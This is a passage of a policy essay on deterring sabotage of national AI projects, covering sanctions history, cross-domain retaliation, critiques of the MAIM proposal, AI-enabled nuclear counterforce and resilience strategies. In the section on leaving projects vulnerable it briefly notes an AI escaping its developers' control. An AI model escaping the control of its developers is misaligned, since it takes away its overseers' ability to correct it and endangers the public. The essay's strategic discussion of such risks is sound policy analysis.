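The United States has used economic penalties against hackers for more than a decade. In May 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with stealing trade secrets, but none has stood trial. Such an indictment mainly shows that investigators can name individuals, which might make a saboteur raise its estimate of *a*, the chance of identification. It also keeps the accused out of countries that might extradite them, but this does little harm to an intelligence service.

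A threat of sanctions may have achieved more. In April 2015 President Obama signed an order that allowed the government to freeze the assets of foreign hackers. That September, shortly before Xi visited Washington, officials signaled that they might use it for the first time, against China (Fortune, 2015). Xi sent a senior envoy, and on September 25 the two presidents agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. FireEye later found that intrusions by Chinese groups had dropped sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, so the threat can't explain all of it. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

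Sanctions that the United States imposed have a weaker record of deterrence. It sanctioned North Korea in January 2015 over the attack on Sony, and North Korean hackers released the destructive WannaCry program two years later. North Korea was already under so many sanctions that a few more made little difference. The United States also sanctioned Russian intelligence agencies in December 2016 for interfering in the presidential election, but Russia went on to hack SolarWinds.

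In the latest Chinese case, by contrast, the United States reportedly backed away from economic retaliation. Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers, had spent years spying inside American telephone companies. In December 2025, NDTV's *US Halted Plans To Sanction Chinese Spy Agency To Maintain Trade Truce* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Washington had dropped plans to sanction China's Ministry of State Security over the campaign. Axios' *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda* (2025) says the administration cared more about managing trade with Beijing than about keeping the promise to strike back at state hackers.

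In 2015 Xi had reason to fear sanctions, but ten years later Washington dropped planned sanctions over the Salt Typhoon hacks because it feared Chinese retaliation. Both cases involved spying rather than sabotage, and a president might accept much more economic pain over the loss of the country's leading AI project. Still, the Salt Typhoon case gives a Chinese planner little reason to think that American sanctions would follow automatically.

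### Believable but perhaps too small

In the earlier model's starting case, the attacker saw a 20 percent chance of retaliation, so the threatened loss had to exceed 600 to deter sabotage. If economic retaliation raised that chance to 80 percent, a loss of more than 150 would be enough. A serious trade penalty might reach that figure, so economic threats are well suited to deterring a rival that would like to slow a competitor but isn't desperate.

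Economic threats work much less well against a frightened rival. If the attacker values the delay at 1,000 instead of 100, the penalty has to exceed 1,500 to deter it, even with an 80 percent chance of retaliation. A government that expects to lose its independence would probably accept a recession to prevent that, since Putin risked a recession over a smaller danger.

Sanctions also deter better when they do their damage quickly. Suppose it takes a loss of 150 to deter an attacker, and sanctions cost it 100 a year. They would take a year and a half to reach 150, so an attacker that expected the AI race to end within a year would count only 100 and go ahead. This favors penalties that take effect at once, such as freezing bank assets or cutting off rented computing. Cutting off chipmaking tools would do more lasting damage, but perhaps too late to matter.

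The United States also can't make some of its best threats because it has already imposed the restrictions. It already keeps its most advanced chips from China, so it can't threaten to withhold them. Analysts at the Institute for Progress had expected rented foreign data centers to supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. Until November 2026 the United States could have threatened to end that access if China sabotaged an American project. If it enforces the new rule strictly, China will lose the access whether or not it sabotages anything. Washington could still offer to restore it in return for restraint, but that would let a rival's AI program grow faster.

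China has more unused economic leverage. Its suspended controls on minerals are ready to use and have already swayed Washington once, so China could credibly threaten to revive them if anyone sabotaged a Chinese AI project. The threat would weaken as American companies found other suppliers.

### What the attacker would lose anyway

Entanglement, in which an attack would also hurt the attacker's own economy, reduces the penalty the victim must threaten. If this harm were 20 in the starting case, the attacker would gain only 40 on average, and the threatened penalty would have to exceed 400 instead of 600.

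Taiwan's chip plants are the strongest example. They make about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips, and Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that a war over the island would cost the world about $10 trillion. China would bear a large part of that loss, and its own chip supply would also suffer. Beijing therefore has a reason to avoid attacking the plants or committing any sabotage that might lead to a war around them.

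The same dependence restrains the victim. An American president deciding whether to bomb a Chinese base would have to consider what would then happen to Taiwan's factories, and more American than Chinese AI depends on them. Hidden sabotage of one company would put little of this trade at risk unless someone discovered it and responded.

Dependence can even make an attack more likely. The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that trade keeps the peace only while states expect it to continue. A state that depends on imports and expects to lose them may fight while it still can. Japan bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington froze its assets and cut off the supply in the summer of 1941, and it attacked Pearl Harbor that December. The embargo was not the only cause, since Japan was already at war in China and wanted an empire.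 But chip controls could create a similar risk, because they give China less to lose from a break with the United States and more reason to fear falling behind.

*The US-China trade war seems to have subsided* (2026) argues that both governments are using the truce to gain an advantage in the next round and that neither has done much to reassure the other. China is building its own chip industry, and the United States is paying for mines and magnet factories. If these efforts succeed, economic retaliation will hurt each country less and so do less to deter it from sabotaging the other.

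## Does retaliation in another domain amount to a second strike, and does it make the rivalry safer?

Sanctions, missiles and nuclear weapons would all survive the sabotage of a data center, much as missile submarines survive an attack on silos. But survival is only one of seven features that Wildeford and Delaney say make nuclear deterrence work. Both sides can recognize the act that calls for retaliation, see it coming and tell who is responsible. The victim's forces survive the attack, and the enemy has no reliable way to stop them. Nuclear weapons are also very unlikely to launch on their own. Finally, the would-be attacker knows all this beforehand.

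Wildeford and Delaney use the list to criticize MAIM. They think it lacks a clear triggering act, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and they are unsure about the other three features. Retaliation in another domain fits the list better than MAIM does, because the victim's other forces survive the sabotage, the attacker could not block many of the possible responses, and ordinary weapons are easier to control than a very powerful AI. The four features MAIM lacks are largely present after a missile strike but mostly absent after hidden sabotage.

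| Property | Nuclear second strike | Retaliation for missile strikes on data centers | Retaliation for hidden sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the means survive? | Yes, by design | Yes, unless the attacker also hits military bases | Yes, unless hackers are in military networks too |
| Possible damage | Destroyed cities | From lost trade to destroyed cities | The same in theory, much milder in practice |
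| Certainty of use | High | Fairly high for conventional weapons, low for nuclear ones | Low, except for mild penalties |
| Attribution | Almost immediate | Almost immediate | Weeks or months, if ever |
| Triggering act | Nuclear explosions | Explosions on home soil | A training run that fails |
| Does it restore what the victim lost? | No | No, but bombing the attacker's data centers might even the race | The same, if the victim dares to do it |

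Retaliation for sabotage is less certain than retaliation for an all-out nuclear attack, mostly because the victim has more left to lose. A nuclear attacker has few worse things left to threaten, but a state whose AI project has been sabotaged still has its cities, trade and army, and the attacker can threaten all of them to discourage retaliation.

In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, the political scientist James Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so a weaker country can prevail if it cares more about the outcome. A saboteur that expects a rival's AI to end its independence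 would accept a very high risk, while the victim might accept less over a few months' delay.

Neither a nuclear second strike nor retaliation in another domain restores what the victim lost. But a nuclear second strike would ruin the attacker, making its gains worthless. A saboteur that suffers sanctions or loses a naval base has still delayed its rival's AI program, and may consider the penalty worth accepting. Only sabotaging the saboteur's own AI program in return could remove that advantage.

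### Sabotage without a culprit

Hendrycks and Khoja reply in AI Frontiers that comparisons with nuclear deterrence judge MAIM by the wrong standard. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack, but MAIM is preemption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. A state sabotages a rival's project because the project looks dangerous, so it doesn't have to wait for an attack or prove who committed one. The racing state doesn't need to know who would sabotage it either, because expecting that someone would can be enough to make it hold back.

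This is a good defense of MAIM's milder forms, but it also shows that the victim is at a disadvantage, since it has to identify the saboteur before it can retaliate, while the saboteur can act on a suspicion and stay anonymous. Attribution still matters to one part of MAIM, because Hendrycks and Khoja want states to use early, limited sabotage to express growing discomfort, and a victim can't negotiate with a state it can't identify.

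The larger difficulty is that preemption alone may not do enough damage to deter a state. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would probably only slow a project. Developers can return to a saved copy, and even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. A state that hopes to dominate the world, or fears that a rival will, is unlikely to give up over a delay. MIRI concludes that the saboteur would have to threaten assets outside AI, or even a wider war. MAIM would then rely on deterrence by punishment and need much of what Hendrycks and Khoja say it can do without.

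Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war. If so, sabotage is self-defense and the victim has no right to retaliate. Few governments would accept this argument today, since they treat building a data center as ordinary business. But a saboteur that accepted the argument would see any retaliation as new aggression and might well strike again.

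### Could a rival's AI disarm the victim?

A state can credibly threaten retaliation only while it has the forces to carry it out. A state that sabotages the leader in AI may overtake it, or the leader may sabotage the runner-up to keep its monopoly. In either case, the victim faces a rival with better AI, which might help the rival find and disable the victim's nuclear weapons.

In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make a disarming attack practical. The attacker would have to destroy almost all of the enemy's silos, mobile launchers and submarines, and avoid unacceptable damage in return. A state able to do this to every other nuclear power at once would have what AI strategists call a decisive strategic advantage. It could sabotage any target without fear of nuclear retaliation.

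Fearon thinks this is unlikely. The attacker would need thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work together on the first try, because nobody can rehearse destroying a real enemy's arsenal. An AI might estimate the odds of success, but its owners could not check the estimate. Hacking the enemy's command system would probably disable it only temporarily, so a physical attack would have to follow.

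The defender can also make the attacker's job harder without advanced AI. It can add decoys, further isolate its command systems from outside networks, or move its missiles at random. If AI made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Fearon suggests, citing a colleague, Russia could put its missile submarines in Lake Baikal and the United States could put its own in Lake Superior. Better missile defenses would not solve the attacker's problem either, because states can deliver warheads in other ways. Russia is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo called Poseidon, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defenses.

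Lawfare adds that nuclear weapons are fairly primitive and that the first ones contained no computing equipment. Delaney expects that even an attack by swarms of tiny drones would miss some launchers and leave the victim with perhaps dozens of usable warheads. Disabling 95 percent of an arsenal of 600 would leave 30, enough to destroy many of the attacker's largest cities.

Fearon's best point is that leaders would have to risk their cities on an untested plan. His argument is weaker on timing. He concedes that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that stay as they are, and that time lags could matter. Armed forces take years to build submarines and reorganize their communications. If a rival's AI improved much faster than that, the victim might be vulnerable until its countermeasures were ready. But the attacker would also need time to build sensors and weapons,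 however capable its AI was.

A victim may lose its milder ways to retaliate long before it loses its nuclear weapons. AI could make conventional missiles better at finding ships and aircraft, and Fearon notes that American forces in the western Pacific are already badly exposed to Chinese missiles. A state whose AI was much better than its rival's at both attacking and defending computers could also disrupt the rival's conventional operations, at least for a time. The victim would still have its nuclear forces but would be less able to respond in a limited way, and a saboteur is least likely to believe a threat of nuclear retaliation.

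Fear of being disarmed can be dangerous even if it is mistaken. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, warns in the same collection that a state may feel compelled to strike first if it thinks a rival is about to neutralize its deterrent. A sabotaged state with that fear might retaliate sooner and harder than it otherwise would, because it would not expect to be able to later.

### Protection for the race itself

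If rivals believe a threat of retaliation, they are less likely to sabotage the project it protects. MAIM relies on fear of sabotage to stop states from racing for dominance, so the threat of retaliation also makes racing safer for the leading state.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a simple game to describe the conflict as supporters of the race see it. If both countries are careful, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the careful country gets nothing. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject this picture and warn that only the order of the numbers matters, but with some invented additions, the game can show what sabotage and retaliation would change.

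Suppose a country that races while its rival is careful can expect to lose 2 points to sabotage. Racing alone is then worth 2 points instead of 4, so the country does better to be careful too, which is worth 3. If it threatens retaliation and halves the chance of sabotage, its expected loss falls to 1, and racing alone is worth 3, the same as restraint. A slightly more convincing threat makes racing the better choice again.

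If rivals believe a state would retaliate only for missile strikes, they could still use MAIM's milder options. But if MIRI is right that those options only delay a project, the threat would deter the attacks most likely to stop it.

Whether this is a loss depends on what the race would bring. In another paper in the RAND collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period before AGI, when states guess at each other's progress and may guess wrong. If she is right, protecting the leader could make war less likely, because a faster and more open race could shorten that period. Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, because competing companies and governments neglect safety to save time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree with him and also question whether the winner of the race could dominate the others. If it couldn't, the leader would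 gain less by racing, and rivals would have less reason to sabotage it.

### The case for promising severe retaliation

Tolerating sabotage might lead to conflict without persuading either state to hold back its AI program. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other in secret, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. MIRI calls this outcome stable but notes that it has seen only a limited number of exercises. In practice, this outcome would mean a permanent covert conflict between two nuclear powers, and each operation could go wrong or spread further than its planners intended. A threat of retaliation that prevented the first attack would also prevent any crisis that attack might have caused.

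Making the threat in advance matters because sabotage may start small. A rival that sees no response to a minor cyberattack may try a larger one, and by the time it tries something the victim can't accept, it may have stopped expecting a response. A clear early commitment would give it a reason not to start. Wildeford and Delaney add that the United States would keep its chance of a decisive victory, which it might use to build a more liberal and democratic world order. They think this policy is not obviously riskier than MAIM if states have failed to coordinate on thresholds.

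If a state threatens the same massive retaliation for every kind of sabotage, an attacker that has decided to go ahead has little reason to choose a mild method. Suppose a desperate rival values the delay from a hidden operation at 160 and the delay from a missile campaign at 800, and retaliation for either would do it 500 in harm. The hidden operation has a 30 percent chance of being caught, so its expected penalty is 150 and the rival gains 10 on average. The missile campaign has a 95 percent chance of bringing retaliation, so its expected penalty is 475 and the rival gains 325. The rival therefore chooses missiles. If the penalty for a missile campaign were 1,000, the rival would lose 150 on average by launching one and would choose the hidden operation instead. It is therefore safer to threaten harsher retaliation for more destructive attacks, even though rivals will then know that hacking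 brings a lighter punishment.

Governments also dislike binding themselves. Karl Mueller, the RAND researcher who later wrote the AGI Rideout paper with Frelinger, observes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats over the past decade. He thinks the most reliable threats are ones a state would want to carry out anyway after an enemy attacked.

Keeping the project's progress secret, as Wildeford and Delaney suggest, would make it harder for a rival to choose when and where to attack. But it would also leave the rival to imagine the worst, which would make the rival harder to deter.

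### The case for leaving projects vulnerable

Retaliation can't protect anyone from an AI that escapes its developers' control, and foreign governments may be the only outsiders able to stop a reckless project. If they are too afraid of retaliation to act, the project may go ahead. People who think researchers can't make superintelligence safe without a long pause therefore have good reason to want AI projects to stay vulnerable to sabotage, even at some risk of war.

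In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which strictly limited their defenses against each other's nuclear missiles. Each accepted that it would remain vulnerable, partly because a country with good defenses might have been tempted to attack. A defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, proposes something similar for AI. States that value stability might agree to keep their computing power in a few places, disclose how much they have and how they are using it, and refrain from hardening it against attack.

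According to Delaney, governments following this policy could put data centers in remote places, away from military bases and vital infrastructure, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. They could also stop short of the highest of RAND's five levels of AI security, which is meant to withstand the most capable foreign hackers. Rivals could then see what a project was doing and disable it with a cyberattack, so they would have less reason to use missiles.

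A government that wants to deter sabotage would instead put likely targets near civilians. Mueller mentions this as a way to make escalation look more likely, and therefore a threat of retaliation more believable. The location of a data center could thus reduce the danger of sabotage or increase the danger of retaliation, but not both.

Terrorists and criminals can exploit weak security as well as foreign governments can. Even "Superintelligence Strategy", the paper that proposed MAIM, calls for keeping dangerous AI away from them. A state that leaves its models poorly guarded so that Beijing can watch them might arm a group much less cautious than Beijing.

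Mueller doubts that the United States could make itself vulnerable enough to reassure China. Its AI industry is large, has plenty of spare capacity and belongs to several private companies, which are unlikely to agree to become easier targets. Vulnerability also reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do serious damage when necessary, and a few cyberattacks, unlike a few nuclear warheads, might not do enough.

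Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about which policy is better. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would be catastrophic for humanity's long-term future will put avoiding escalation first. Someone who strongly objects to China controlling much of that future may want Washington to resist MAIM, even if a slower race would give researchers more time to make AI safe.

A government could reduce the conflict by promising to retaliate for sabotage only if the sabotaged project had met international safety and security standards. Rivals would then have less to gain by attacking a careful project. Brundage proposes such standards, with penalties ranging from lost access to chips to, in extreme cases, the threat of force by a coalition. He distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the target would have broken a known rule.

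Someone would have to check that each project was keeping to the rules. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states will find it harder to observe each other's progress than the MAIM proposal acknowledges. MIRI would therefore set limits much earlier, on the production of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can see more easily. These limits would be simpler to enforce but would also prevent a lot of harmless AI development.

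### Mutual restraint and resilience

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards. He thinks nuclear peace came from each side's inability to launch a successful first strike, not from constant threats to launch one. Under his alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress. They would also invest in intelligence about AI programs and attacks, avoid falling decisively behind, and make their societies more resilient, from AI infrastructure to disaster recovery.

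Mazarr still wants to preserve the means to retaliate "across a wide range of tools", so that no attacker could expect to go unpunished. This is cross-domain deterrence, but with restraint and resilience it could rely on milder penalties. Better intelligence would help direct them at the right country.

The plan depends heavily on gradual progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive unevenly, with no single moment at which one state can impose its will on the rest. He also reports that, by most accounts, Chinese officials do not expect a sudden strategic defeat. If he is right, neither government will often have to choose between striking now and submitting forever. But the AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter think full automation of AI research is close. If that automation caused a sudden jump in capability, states would find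 it much harder to keep their promises not to interfere, just when those promises mattered most.

Mazarr admits that China and the United States trust each other too little for promises to be enough, and that the situation could change if a single, clear threshold emerged. In a crisis, his plan is probably less dangerous than MAIM because it gives neither side a standing reason to attack an AI project. It is less helpful against an accident because, although it calls for better alignment and control of AI, a government that ignored this advice would face no threat from abroad.

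### Riding out an attack

Nuclear planners say that a country "rides out" an attack if it waits until it has been hit before deciding how to respond. The alternative is to launch on warning, while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, which leaves only minutes to discover a false alarm. A country can ride out an attack and still retaliate if enough of its forces survive.

Frelinger and Mueller apply the idea to AI. Their AGI Rideout strategy combines a resilient AI ecosystem with ways to counter an adversary's rapidly improving AI-enabled weapons. It aims to avoid a strategic disaster and keep as many options open as possible, whoever reaches AGI first, and does not try to win the race or slow it down.

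A resilient victim that can resume training within weeks can spend months establishing who was responsible before it retaliates, so it is less likely to punish the wrong state. It can also choose a milder response, because it has lost less. However, a victim that has already recovered may see little reason to retaliate at all, and a rival that expects this would discount the threat.

The other half of the strategy could make the United States less likely to sabotage China's AI program. A government that believes it can survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack the rival's project, and China might find that more reassuring than a promise not to attack. Much would depend on which countermeasures Washington chose. Backup communications threaten nobody, but a system that could shoot down most Chinese missiles would look to Beijing like preparation for a first strike.

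Resilience costs money and can slow development, so companies in a race may resist it. Another RAND paper, *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), argues for resilience and risk management as central parts of a competitive strategy. That argument may appeal more to companies than a request to sacrifice speed for national security.

### Hardening and dispersal

A government could also concentrate on protecting its AI projects. Mueller lists four ways to do this: intercept attacks, hide the targets or deceive the attacker, strengthen the sites, and build enough spare capacity to recover. These measures work whether or not anybody believes the government's threats. But the government has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for the weakest point that remains. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the largest data centers are hard to put underground because they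 use so much equipment and give off so much heat.

Hardening can't replace retaliation completely, because some attacks take so few resources that, as Mueller points out, even a tiny chance of success may make them worth trying. In the earlier model's starting case, cutting the sabotage's chance of success from 60 percent to 5 percent would lower the penalty needed for deterrence from 600 to 50. An ordinary trade penalty might be enough then, but if the government threatened nothing, hackers would still have reason to keep trying.

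Spreading computing power across many sites would make a project harder to cripple but also harder for rivals to monitor. Putting some sites in allied countries would add spare capacity, but the government might then have to convince rivals that it would retaliate for sabotage there too.

Construction could be the most dangerous period, because a rival that sees a project becoming untouchable may attack while it still can. In 2012 Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, warned that Iran would soon enter a "zone of immunity" as it moved uranium enrichment into a plant under a mountain at Fordow. Israel did not attack then, but American bombers hit Fordow in June 2025. A state that only fears sabotage would build the same defenses as one with belligerent intentions, so Hendrycks and Khoja go too far when they think heavy hardening would give rivals ample confirmation of such intentions. But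 a frightened rival might still interpret it that way.

Protection against hackers could also push a determined saboteur toward missiles. Missile strikes are easier to deter than hacking, so a rival that only wanted a commercial or military advantage would probably not launch one. But a rival convinced that it was about to lose its independence might launch one anyway, and the defense against hackers would then have helped to start a war.
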